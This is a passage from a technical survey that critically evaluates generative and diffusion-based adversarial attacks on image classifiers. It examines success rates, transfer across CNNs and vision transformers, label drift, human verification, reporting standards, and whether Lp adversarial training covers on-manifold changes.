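PGD also beats a certified classifier if the attack's radius is large enough. Song and colleagues raised the radius of a 100-step PGD attack until it succeeded about as often as their code search. This took a radius of 0.31 against the Raghunathan classifier and 0.2 against Wong and Kolter's, two to three times the 0.1 that both certificates cover. Workers then saw pairs of one attacked and one real digit and picked out the attacked one. Dunn and colleagues ran a similar test on their fine-tuned GAN. All figures in the table are percentages.

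| Target | Attack | Success | Workers picked out the attacked digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan | PGD, radius 0.31 | 86.0 | 92.9 |
| Raghunathan | Code search | 86.6 | 76.8 |
| Wong and Kolter | PGD, radius 0.2 | 83.5 | 87.6 |
| Wong and Kolter | Code search | 88.8 | 78.2 |
| Wong and Kolter | Fine-tuned GAN | 80 | 76 |

People spotted all of these attacks more often than the 50% expected from guessing, but they spotted the GAN images less often than the PGD images. The gap between PGD and the code search was about 16 points for one classifier and 9 for the other. The generator's contribution here is to make the attacks harder to spot, since PGD fooled both classifiers without a generator.

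The success column mixes two measures. For the GAN attacks, it gives the share of misclassified images whose label people confirmed. Song and colleagues don't describe labelling the PGD images, so the PGD figures are presumably the share of digits that the classifier got wrong. Most of those digits probably kept their label. At radius 0.31, PGD can raise a black pixel only to 0.31 and lower a white one only to 0.69, so the stroke stays brighter than the background.

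Song and colleagues expected the gap in detectability to grow as generators improved, but later evidence doesn't clearly support this. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which builds its images in a generative model's latent space, had eight participants judge 50 images from each method. They called 91.5% of unmodified images original, but only 19.0% of the attack's images, about the same as for strong attacks that change pixels directly. The paper treats these results as only a rough indication because the study was so small.

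### Success rates near 100%

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, states that any attack with no limit on distortion should eventually reach 100% success, since it can turn the picture into one of another class. If it doesn't, the researchers have applied the attack incorrectly. By this standard, AdvDiffuser's near-100% success on ImageNet shows that the attack works properly, but not that diffusion models expose a special weakness.

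Attacks without a generative model can do as well or better. GA-PGD reduced the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' hardened ImageNet classifiers to at most 5.6%. Fazlija and colleagues ran six attacks on 2,966 photographs that their hardened ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The recolouring attack Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92.2% of them, while the three diffusion attacks succeeded on 45.2% (DiffAttack), 42.8% (ACA) and 8.1% (the method of Zhang and colleagues).

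AdvDiffuser left a ResNet-50 from the same developers with 0.2% accuracy, but the choice of images may explain part of the contrast. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 random test images and don't report the networks' accuracy on them before the attack. Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that the classifier had labelled with the highest confidence, which makes the attack harder. Their success rates also rely on unconfirmed labels.

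The 2019 guide recommends reporting how much distortion an unbounded attack needs, as a mean or median distance or as a curve of success against distance. Researchers can also set a distance threshold and count any image beyond it as a failure. Chen and colleagues drew curves of success against distance for one hardened network, using four automatic measures. AdvDiffuser's smaller perceptual changes at the same success rate are better evidence for the diffusion model than its near-100% success rate.

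Without such curves, a table of success rates can compare attacks that change the image by very different amounts. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports an average LPIPS distance from the original of 0.143 for DiffAttack's images and 0.738 for NatADiff's. By that measure, DiffAttack makes small changes to the original, while NatADiff produces a largely different picture.

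An image generated from scratch has no original to measure distance from, so a plot can use the share of labels that people confirm instead, as in Zhang and colleagues' MNIST comparison.

The guide's argument is weaker against success rates with confirmed labels, because turning a 3 into an 8 no longer counts as a success. Each confirmed success is a real error by the classifier, but a search with unlimited attempts will find such errors in any imperfect classifier. The number of attempts the search needs is therefore more informative than whether it succeeds.

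### Unequal effort and selective reporting

Comparisons between attacks often give one side more computation. Song and colleagues ran the PGD baseline for 20 steps on their SVHN and CelebA networks, but ran their own search over latent codes for 200 or 300 steps per attempt, with as many attempts as it needed. AdvDiffuser computes up to 10,000 classifier gradients for one ImageNet image, 25 at each of 400 denoising steps, although it often stops early.

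More queries can also reduce how much an attack needs to change an image. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, doubling Latent-HSJA's queries to the classifier from 360 to 720 lowered the attack's average LPIPS distance from 0.212 to 0.184.

The images printed in a paper may also be unrepresentative. When Fazlija and colleagues ran three published recolouring attacks, the changes were more conspicuous than in the original papers' figures. They suggest that the original authors may have chosen flattering samples, or that the hardened classifier they themselves attacked required larger changes. Dunn and colleagues label the ImageNet pictures in their main text as selected successes. Chen and colleagues say they did not cherry-pick their generated faces, and they mark the incoherent ones with a red border.

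An average over classes can hide large differences. The 88.8% average weights each digit equally, but people reject over 40% of the candidates when an attacker needs a forged 1. A defender may also care much more about some errors than others, such as a classifier confusing a stop sign with a speed limit sign.

The generator's training data can raise or lower the measured success rate. Song and colleagues also trained their GANs on the test images. A GAN that had memorised those images could return near-copies of digits the classifier already misread, and the search would count these as successes. This probably explains little of the 88.8% success rate, since the classifier misreads so few test digits, but measuring each generated image's distance from its nearest test image would settle the question.

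The opposite problem can arise when a classifier has trained on generated images, because images from a similar generator then resemble its training data. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Chen and colleagues attacked, the one trained on images from a diffusion model kept only 2 points more accuracy than the one trained on extra photographs, so this resemblance helped little, if at all.

### The unattacked generator as a control

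A generator's ordinary images will fool any classifier some of the time, so an attack's success rate means little without the rate for unattacked images. Dunn and colleagues ran a control with their GAN before fine-tuning it. Workers confirmed the intended label on 66% of the misclassified images in the control, compared with 80% after fine-tuning. For targeted attacks, the figure rose from 58% to 80%. They don't report how often the classifier misclassified images without fine-tuning.

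The control's 66% is compatible with an original GAN that rarely drew the wrong digit. Workers saw only images that the classifier had apparently got wrong, and a good classifier's apparent errors include most of the generator's real errors. In the invented example, 96% of the 1,000 starting images show the intended class, compared with only 60 of the 100 that the classifier appears to get wrong before the attack.

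This also explains how an attack can raise the share of confirmed labels. Fine-tuning creates many new misclassified images in which the digit is still readable, so the generator's own mistakes become a smaller part of the total. Fine-tuning doesn't have to improve the drawings to do this, and the workers' judgements suggest that it didn't. Workers failed to pick out the generated digit from among nine real ones 53% of the time before fine-tuning and 50% after.

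The control would be more useful if it included the classifier's error rate on the unmodified GAN's images, which would show how many errors the attack adds. It would also help to include how often people confirm the label on a random sample of those images, which would show how often the generator draws what its user requested.

*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) reports a baseline of this kind for images from laser scanners. It lists the target network's accuracy for each class on 1,024 unattacked generated images next to its accuracy on attacked ones. It also applies ordinary norm-bounded attacks to already generated images. This is fairer than comparing PGD on photographs with a diffusion attack on synthetic images, because the target may classify synthetic images less accurately even without an attack.

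### Reporting checklist

A paper that gives the following information lets readers recompute its success rates and compare them with others:

1. The number of images left at each stage: starting codes or photographs drawn, images that showed the intended class, images the classifier then got right, images that fooled it, and images with a confirmed label. In the invented example these are 1,000, 960, 900, 810 and 567.
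2. The attempts allowed per starting point, the gradient steps or queries per attempt, and the computing time, for the baselines as well as the new attack.
3. The classifier's name, the radius and norm of its training or certificate, and its accuracy on unmodified images and under AutoAttack.
4. Success at several attack strengths, plotted against distance from the original or, for images made from scratch, against the share of confirmed labels.
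5. The result of an attack without a generative model, with its radius enlarged until it succeeds equally often, and the share of confirmed labels for both attacks.
6. The classifier's error on unattacked images from the same generator, and the share of those images that show the intended class.
7. Results for every intended class, and for every pair of classes in a targeted attack, including pairs with no successes.
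8. Whether the generator trained on the test images, and whether the classifier trained on generated ones.
9. How the authors chose the pictures in their figures. A random draw that includes failures is best.
10. The exact question put to raters, how many took part, how many the researchers excluded and why, and what they paid. Fazlija and colleagues also recommend reporting the raters' demographics and the time they spent.

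## Testing transfer to other architectures

A search that uses a classifier's own gradients may find flaws that only that classifier has. If the images also fool networks with a different design, the weakness is probably more general, and an attacker can exploit it without access to the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for images using the gradients of one model, the surrogate, and then tries them on others. These tests depend on correct labels even more than white-box tests do, because an image that no longer shows its intended class will seem to fool every model that classifies it correctly.

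### Verified digits on other classifiers

Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on the digits their code search had made against the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. They used only the digits whose intended label people had confirmed, about 7,700 out of 9,000. They did the same with the digits that carried added noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

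| Classifier | Test digits | Generated digits | Generated digits with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry architecture, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan, certified | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Wong and Kolter, certified | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

Without noise, the three uncertified networks lost only 4 to 7 points of accuracy. The surrogate misclassified every one of these digits, so most of the errors the search found were specific to the surrogate. Song and colleagues describe the transfer as moderate.

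The two certified networks lost 14 and 19 points. Their certificates cover only small changes to test digits, and both networks were already less accurate than the others on ordinary digits, so they may just be less accurate on unusual handwriting. Song and colleagues did not test the five classifiers on unattacked digits from the same GAN, so the table doesn't show how much of each loss came from the attack and how much from the general difficulty of generated digits.

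The 35.2% reduction in the paper's introduction refers to the largest fall, from 98.2% to 63.0%. It occurred only with the added noise, which can be three times the certified radius of 0.1. The ordinary networks lost far more accuracy with noise than without it, while the adversarially trained ResNet held up best. This pattern is usual for a pixel attack, so the results without noise are better evidence of what the generator contributes.

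The attack was targeted, but the table counts any wrong answer as an error, so it doesn't show whether the other networks predicted the attacker's target digit.

### Searching a diffusion latent with a surrogate

Later attacks start from a photograph and search the latent space of Stable Diffusion for a nearby image that fools a surrogate. Two of the best known are DiffAttack and Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), both from 2023. Three different groups developed DiffAttack, ACA and AdvDiffuser.

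Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, present DiffAttack. It first runs the denoising process backwards to find a noisy latent from which the diffusion model would regenerate the photograph. It goes back only 5 of 20 steps, so the layout of the picture survives. It then adjusts this latent 30 times, minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

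$$10\,L_{\text{attack}} + 10000\,L_{\text{transfer}} + 100\,L_{\text{structure}}$$

The first loss falls as the surrogate becomes less likely to give the correct label. The second uses the diffusion model's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture relates to each word of the prompt. The prompt names the object, and the loss is the variance of the object's map, so minimising it spreads the attention evenly over the picture. Chen, Chen and colleagues treat the diffusion model as a second recogniser to fool along with the surrogate. The third loss keeps another set of internal maps, which represent the picture's structure, close to those of the original picture.

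The cross-attention loss contributes little. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding it lowered the other models' average accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.4%. Removing the diffusion model and changing pixels directly by up to 16/255 raised their accuracy to 74.5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from searching in the latent space.

ACA, from *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), traces the photograph all the way back to the starting noise over 50 steps, using a prompt that a captioning model writes. It then runs what amounts to PGD on that noise. Each of ten updates changes every value by up to 0.04, and the total change δ to any value can't exceed 0.1.

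Computing the gradient through 50 denoising steps would take too much memory, so ACA uses a shortcut. In a diffusion model, the noisy latent z_t is a mixture of the clean latent z₀ and noise ε:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_t} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

At the noisiest step this is about 14.58, and ACA uses that constant in place of the whole chain of derivatives. The approximation treats ε as fixed, although the denoising network computes it from z_t. The constant's value doesn't affect the search, because each update uses only the signs of the normalised gradients. In effect, ACA changes the starting noise in the direction that the surrogate's gradient gives for the finished image.

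The limit of 0.1 applies to the noise, so it sets no useful bound on how much the finished image can differ from the photograph. The same is true of AdvDiffuser's small steps.

Both attacks are slow. DiffAttack takes about 30 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, and ACA takes about 125 seconds on a faster A100. Most pixel attacks in DiffAttack's comparison take less than a second.

### From CNNs to vision transformers

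Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters across an image, while vision transformers split the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. An attack that transfers only among CNNs may exploit something specific to those filters, so transfer from a CNN to a transformer is a harder test.

Both papers used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tried ResNet-50, a CNN, as a surrogate. The table shows the average percentage of images that the other models misclassified, with no attack and under several attacks. These target models are all ordinary networks, four or five CNNs and four transformers in each paper. S²I-FGSM is a pixel attack with a radius of 16/255, and Natural Color Fool is the recolouring attack that Fazlija and colleagues also tested.

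| Test | Attack | Other CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack paper | None | 12 | 5 |
| DiffAttack paper | S²I-FGSM | 80 | 40 |
| DiffAttack paper | Natural Color Fool | 52 | 29 |
| DiffAttack paper | DiffAttack | 70 | 53 |
| ACA paper | None | 8 | 6 |
| ACA paper | Natural Color Fool | 49 | 33 |
| ACA paper | ACA | 63 | 55 |

Natural Color Fool did about equally well in both papers, so the two tests seem similarly difficult. DiffAttack transferred better than the pixel attack, S²I-FGSM, only on transformers. S²I-FGSM transferred better on CNNs, and the averages over all ten targets were almost the same, at 60.8% for DiffAttack and 59.1% for S²I-FGSM.

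Combining pixel attacks improves their transfer further. With VGG-19, another CNN, as the surrogate, a combination of three caused errors on 73.8% of images on average, compared with 61.8% for DiffAttack. The combination also changed the images about twice as much, as measured by LPIPS distance (0.295 compared with 0.150).

The choice of surrogate matters at least as much as the attack. DiffAttack images made on Inception-v3 caused errors on only 34.6% of images on average, and on 27% against transformers. ACA's average error rate was between 54.4% and 59.5% with each of its four surrogates.

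The two attacks also transfer differently when the surrogate is a transformer. DiffAttack images made on ViT-B fooled other transformers more often than CNNs (76% against 62%), while ACA images made on the same model fooled both at similar rates (57% and 59%). Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the similar rates to their search moving along the set of natural images, whose difficulty doesn't depend on the model's architecture. Another possible explanation is that some of the ACA images no longer show their original object.

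Neither attack gives an attacker without access to the target model much control over which wrong class it predicts. When Chen, Chen and colleagues changed DiffAttack to aim for a particular wrong class, the other models assigned that class to images made on VGG-19 only 0.1% of the time. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased this to 3.7%, but the LPIPS distance rose from 0.143 to 0.508, so those images were heavily altered.

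### Which defended models the papers used

Both papers also report results on "defended" models, including two versions of Inception-v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2, all from ensemble adversarial training. DiffAttack is also tested on Adv-Inc-v3, an earlier adversarially trained Inception-v3. DiffAttack used an ordinary Inception-v3 as the surrogate for making its images, and ACA used ViT-B. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified. PI-FGSM is a pixel attack that spreads its changes over patches of the image. In the DiffAttack paper, it uses the same surrogate as DiffAttack.

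| Target | No attack (ACA paper) | ACA | DiffAttack | PI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Inc-v3 | not tested | not tested | 54.0 | 57.7 |
| Inc-v3, ensemble of 3 | 6.8 | 59.8 | 56.2 | 55.0 |
| Inc-v3, ensemble of 4 | 8.9 | 62.2 | 56.9 | 55.4 |
| IncRes-v2, ensemble | 2.6 | 53.6 | 41.7 | 38.0 |

PI-FGSM, which doesn't use a diffusion model, did about as well as DiffAttack on these targets, but its images were much more visibly altered. The DiffAttack paper doesn't give the defended models' errors on unattacked photographs, which could be higher than in the ACA paper. The ordinary Inception-v3 misclassified 19.5% of unattacked images in the DiffAttack paper, compared with 4.8% in the ACA paper, probably because Chen, Chen and colleagues shrank the photographs from 299 to 224 pixels a side to suit Stable Diffusion.

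These defended networks date from 2017 and 2018, and their training was much weaker than the PGD training behind the RobustBench leaders. It used perturbations that take a single gradient step of full length:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Unlike PGD training, this method can make a network robust to the one-step search but not to all perturbations of that size. Training can curve the loss around each image so that the gradient at the starting point is misleading, but a search that recomputes the gradient after a small step will still find a perturbation that fools the network.

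Ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and colleagues presented in 2018, reduces this problem by taking some of the one-step perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, whose gradients the network in training can't distort. Networks trained this way are reasonable targets for a transfer attack because the method was designed to withstand transferred perturbations. However, a multi-step attack with access to their gradients usually fools them on almost every image, so they aren't robust in the sense that RobustBench measures.

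The adversarially trained ResNet, one of five classifiers in Song and colleagues' transfer test, was trained with PGD and misclassified 6.3% of the confirmed digits without noise. The closest comparison on ImageNet is Fazlija and colleagues' test, where DiffAttack and ACA both failed on more than half of the images even though they targeted the hardened ResNet-50 directly. ACA therefore did better against the 2018 networks, without access to their gradients, than against this ResNet-50, although the high-confidence photographs in Fazlija and colleagues' test account for some of the gap.

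The transfer tests in Zhang et al. and SemDiff are also inconclusive, because none of the defended ImageNet classifiers they attack is among the current leaders in robustness.

The remaining defences in the two papers mostly clean up the image before classifying it. DiffPure, for example, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. Placed in front of the Inception-v3 surrogate, it raised accuracy from 0.2% to 52.6% on images from DI-FGSM, a simpler pixel attack. On DiffAttack's images, it raised accuracy only from 13.9% to 27.8%. DiffAttack's changes have already passed through a denoising process, so a second one removes less of them. The DiffPure results are better evidence that diffusion attacks have a distinct advantage than the results on the old Inception networks.

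### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The newer attacks are designed to keep the picture closer to the original while improving transfer. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) criticises the earlier approach of optimising the latent for both goals at once. It shows that even slight noise in the starting latent can visibly change the picture, and that adversarial noise does this more readily than random noise. It also warns that a search can raise its success rate by making the picture less like the original.

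Its attack, APA, therefore works in two stages. The first fits a small set of extra weights to the diffusion model so that it reproduces the photograph even when the latent is perturbed. The second searches for a latent that fools the surrogate, and also uses the surrogate's gradient to guide individual denoising steps. It computes this gradient on an estimate of the finished image blended with the original, because the surrogate was not trained to classify partly denoised images.

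APA averages the gradient over several versions of the image to avoid overfitting to the surrogate. It makes each version by mixing the final image with an estimate from one denoising step, then resizing the result, padding it and changing its brightness. The averaged gradient does little to favor a perturbation that works on only one exact image.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, object that DiffAttack and ACA disturb a single latent and leave the remaining denoising steps to run without correction, so small errors build up. Their attack, HAM, changes the latent at every step from an intermediate point onwards:

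$$\hat z_t = z_t + s_t\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\Pi_\perp(g_t)\big), \qquad s_t = s_T\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_T}}$$

Here g_t is the surrogate's gradient with momentum from earlier steps. The projection Π⊥ removes the part of the gradient that points along the model's noise estimate, so the attack interferes less with denoising. The step size s_t shrinks with the remaining noise.

After each change, HAM resets the mean and variance of every channel of the latent to those of the clean photograph at the same step. It also drops the text prompt, which Wang, Wang and colleagues regard as a source of instability. The reset keeps the latent statistically similar to the denoising network's usual inputs, but it doesn't determine which object the picture shows, because two pictures of different animals can have the same channel means and variances.

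The paper reports gains over earlier attacks of 10% to 20% in transfer to ordinary models, more than 10.5% in success rate against defended ones, and 16.7% in LPIPS. These figures could be relative gains or percentage points. If an earlier attack succeeds 58% of the time, a relative gain of 10.5% raises the rate to about 64%, while a gain of 10.5 percentage points raises it to 68.5%. The gains also don't measure how many of the extra successes still show the original object.

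### When label drift looks like transfer

If an attack turns a photograph of a dog into one of a cat, the surrogate and every other accurate model will classify it as a cat. An evaluation that keeps the "dog" label will count this as a successful transfer to all of them, whatever their architecture or training. Label drift therefore produces the same result as a highly transferable attack, and using better classifiers doesn't prevent this.

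The digits of Song and colleagues show how large the effect can be. The ordinary network with the Madry architecture misclassified 4.9% of the digits with confirmed labels. People did not confirm 14.8% of the digits from the search. If Song and colleagues had left these in, and the network had disagreed with the intended label on all of them, its apparent error would have been

$$0.852 \times 4.9\% + 14.8\% \approx 19\%$$

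which is almost four times the measured figure.

If a share d of the images has drifted out of its original class and the targets disagree with the old label on all of them, the success rate on the remaining images is (s − d)/(1 − d), where s is the reported rate. ACA's reported 59.5% for images transferred from ResNet-50 would fall to 55% if 10% of them had drifted, 42% if 30% had, and 19% if 50% had.

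Nobody knows which of these is closest for ACA. Chen, Li and colleagues show some cases in which the main object changes, and suggest that poor captions are the cause, but they did not have people label the images. ACA's images did better than the unmodified photographs on automatic quality scores. These scores were mostly trained on ratings of photographic appeal, so they would not penalise an attractive picture of the wrong object.

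Chen, Chen and colleagues, who developed DiffAttack, found a clear case of drift in a rival attack, Natural Color Fool. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Natural Color Fool left other models with 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet but only 18.3% on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. They point out that many of these species differ in colour, so recolouring a bird can change its species and inflate the success rate. DiffAttack left the bird classifiers with 18.0% accuracy, and nobody checked whether its birds had kept their species.

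The structure controls that DiffAttack uses to limit drift from the original image also lower its success rate. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing them raised the average error on other models from 61.8% to 74.5% and the LPIPS distance from 0.150 to 0.279. Chen, Chen and colleagues removed the controls to compare DiffAttack with pixel attacks that distort images equally, but they note that images made without such controls may lose most of their original content. Some of the 12.7-point increase in error may therefore be due to drift.

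#### Controls that separate the two

The most direct control is the one Song and colleagues used, which is to have people label the images first and test transfer only on those with confirmed labels. For diffusion attacks this should come before any comparison between architectures. Several other checks are cheap enough to run on every image:

| Check | Expected with real transfer | Expected with label drift |
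|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the photograph through the generator without an attack | Few errors | Few errors, unless the generator itself changes the object |
| Move the latent by the same distance in a random direction | Few errors | Often more errors, if latent changes of that size alter the object |
| Compare the wrong answers of several accurate models | Answers often differ | Models agree on the new class |
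| Repeat with a surrogate from another family | Success usually higher on targets similar to the surrogate | Success about the same on all targets |

ACA's paper includes the first check, in which rebuilding the photographs raised the average error only from 6.8% to 7.4%. The inversion and the diffusion model therefore do not explain ACA's high rates, but the check cannot rule out that the search itself changed the object.

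If a CNN, a transformer and a model trained on captions all classify an image that originally showed a dog as a cat, the image probably does show a cat, because specific wrong answers rarely transfer between models. DiffAttack's targeted attacks, for example, transferred only 0.1% of the time. Models can also agree because some ImageNet classes are nearly indistinguishable, so this check should first group related classes, as Hu and colleagues did.

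The fourth check is the weakest because ACA's even success across architectures is consistent with both label drift and a weakness that all the models share. Only human labels can distinguish the two. A good test would collect human labels for a few hundred ACA and DiffAttack images and recompute the success rates for each family of targets, including a PGD-trained network. If ACA's rates stayed near 55% on images that people still assigned to the original class, that would be strong evidence of a weakness common to CNNs and transformers.

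## Judging whether Lp robustness covers the wrong changes

When people confirm what the generated images show, and the images fool several architectures, the errors are real, but they aren't enough to establish that Lp training protects a classifier against the wrong changes. Lp-trained classifiers may fail on these images because the training doesn't help with that kind of change, because it makes them worse at it, or because they are less accurate in general. To find out which, researchers have to test Lp-trained and ordinary classifiers on the same kinds of change.

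### Changes at different layers of a generator

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, ran such a test on ImageNet. They used BigGAN, which passes a code through a sequence of layers before it becomes a picture. The early layers mostly determine shapes and layout, and the later ones determine edges and textures. The GAN code search of Song and colleagues changes only the code. Dunn and colleagues also change the numbers that each layer passes to the next, called activations. If g_i is the i-th layer and p_i the change made after it, the altered image is

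$$g'(z; p_0,\dots,p_n) = (g'_n \circ \cdots \circ g'_1)(z + p_0), \qquad g'_i(a) = g_i(a) + p_i$$

The attacker can restrict the changes to some of the layers. In one example, the changes make a classifier label a picture of a volcano as a goldfish. Those in the early layers darken the sky and add an eruption and a rocky outcrop, while those in the later layers alter the texture of the trees and cloud.

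For each image, the search picks a random wrong class and adjusts the changes to the activations by gradient descent until the classifier predicts that class. It scales each activation's change by that activation's usual spread. The limit on the total size of the changes starts at 1 and rises after every step. The size at which the classifier predicts the chosen class measures robustness, so a higher number means a more robust classifier.

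Dunn and colleagues tested two ordinary networks, a ResNet-50 and the more accurate EfficientNet-B4, and two adversarially trained ResNet-50s. The table gives each network's accuracy on unmodified photographs and the average size of the change needed to fool it.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | First six layers | Middle six | Last six | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary | 85.16 | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
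| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.15 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 57.90 | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 55.45 | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

The L-infinity network was trained at the usual radius of 4/255. The paper gives the other network's L2 radius as 0.3, probably a misprint for 3.0. An L2 change of 0.3 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture would shift each color value by about a fifth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, and training against such tiny changes should not lower accuracy by 18 points.

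Texture changes, made in the generator's last six layers, had to be 14 to 19 times larger to fool the adversarially trained networks than to fool the ordinary ResNet-50. But the adversarially trained networks were fooled by changes of shape and scene, made in the first six layers, that were only about a third as large as those the ResNet-50 required. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on texture. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, so it depends more on coarse features, some of which can also be unreliable.

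The paper's abstract calls adversarial training against pixel changes "counterproductive" for coarse-grained changes. An earlier version did not limit the claim to coarse changes. The limit is necessary because, when the attacker could alter all of the generator's layers, fooling the adversarially trained networks took changes more than eight times larger than fooling the ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker with access to the whole generator has no reason to use only its first six layers. The description therefore applies to a defender who expects changes of shape and scene but not of texture.

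The all-layers column is also the least reliable. Any change to the middle six layers is also an allowed change to all layers, so the smallest all-layers change can't be larger than the smallest middle-layers change. Yet the reported values for the L2-trained network are 36 for all layers and 21 for the middle six, so the search evidently doesn't find the smallest change.

One reason may be that the limit grows by 3% plus 0.1 at each step. If the changes always reach the limit, a size of 4.2 takes about 19 steps and a size of 36 takes about 75, so the numbers partly measure how long the search took. With the smallest value in each row instead, the hardened networks are still about five times better than the ordinary ResNet-50, and no better than EfficientNet-B4, which had no adversarial training.

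#### The human check

The earlier version used a single blind labeller. In the later version, five people vote on each image, though the average sizes in the table are the same. In a typical test, the judges looked at 192 unaltered BigGAN images that the classifier had assigned to the intended class. They rejected 53 of them, more than a quarter, before any attack. Dunn and colleagues dropped these images.

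The judges who had accepted an original then saw the altered version beside it and chose among four answers, the first of which was that it shows the intended class. This design favours that answer, since the judges already knew what the picture was supposed to show. But Dunn and colleagues used it for all four networks. Their plots count a change of class as a failed attack, and they also show the hardened networks doing worse on early-layer changes.

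On MNIST, adversarial training helped against changes in the last four layers of a small GAN but made almost no difference against changes in the first four. Dunn and colleagues think the digits are too simple to have many coarse features. Their evidence of harm for coarse changes therefore comes from two hardened networks, one generator and one dataset.

### Errors on and off the manifold

Only a tiny fraction of the possible lists of 3,072 pixel values look like photographs, and researchers call this set the data manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified image in this set. Nobody has an exact description of the set, so researchers approximate it with a generative model.

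In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold is known exactly, using the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known formulas. They ran PGD on classifiers of these letters, then looked for the point on the manifold closest to each attacked image. It was almost always the original image, so PGD had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold.

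A well-trained classifier's loss is close to zero all along the manifold near a test image, so the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, points away from the manifold. An ordinary Lp attack follows this gradient and produces a perturbation that looks like noise.

To find errors on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues encode an image x of class y as a code z and search near it:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

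Here dec is the decoder that turns a code into an image, and η is 0.3. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, the attack used a separate generator trained on each class. It made changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

They then trained the same network on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each version. As the test error fell with more data, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The pixel attack's success rate barely changed, except on adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new images, and that Lp robustness is a separate property. The connection between on-manifold errors and test error was weaker for clothing images, where their generators were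 less accurate.

On this account, an image generator that fools a hardened classifier has found the kind of mistake that test accuracy already measures. The results of Dunn and colleagues fit this well, since their four networks rank in the same order by accuracy as by the size of the early-layer change they withstood, from EfficientNet-B4 at the top to the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 at the bottom. The hardened networks may have done badly on changes of shape because adversarial training lowered their accuracy by about 20 points, not because it taught them to rely on the wrong features. Four networks are too few to decide this, and they differ in more than accuracy.

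The attacks can still do harm under this account. On-manifold attack success and test error rise and fall together, but attack success can be much higher because an attack searches for the worst image near each starting point, while a test set samples images at random. A classifier that misreads 2% of ordinary digits may also misread at least one image near almost every digit.

#### Generators that don't separate the classes

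An on-manifold example has to keep its class, which Stutz and colleagues define as the original class still having the highest true probability. To ensure this, they rely on a separate generator for each class. For example, a generator trained only on 5s should have no latent code that produces a 6.

They also tried one generator for all classes. Even with the allowed step cut from 0.3 to 0.1, the attack often moved images across the true class boundary. Training classifiers on these images with their original labels gave slightly lower accuracy on new images than ordinary training, whereas training on images from class-specific generators had raised it.

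Limiting the size of a latent step therefore doesn't ensure that the image keeps its label. This matters for diffusion attacks such as ACA, which search the noise of a model trained on many kinds of pictures, with only a caption to keep the subject the same. A class-conditional generator falls between the two cases because it takes the class as an input but uses the same network for all classes.

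### Which directions adversarial training covers

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that Lp adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold changes. They prove this for a simplified problem in which each class is a Gaussian distribution, wide in some directions and narrow in others. The wide directions represent changes that occur in natural data, and the narrow ones represent changes that rarely occur.

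An ordinary learner estimates the variance λ of the cloud in each direction correctly. A learner trained on worst-case perturbed points ends up with a different estimate, λ̂:

$$\frac{\hat\lambda}{\lambda} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{L\lambda} + \frac14}$$

The constant L penalizes the size of the perturbation, so a larger L means a weaker attacker. With L = 10, the learner overestimates the variance by 2% in a direction with variance 10, and by a factor of almost 14 in a direction with variance 0.01. Adversarial training thus prepares the learner for extra variation mainly in directions where natural data has almost none.

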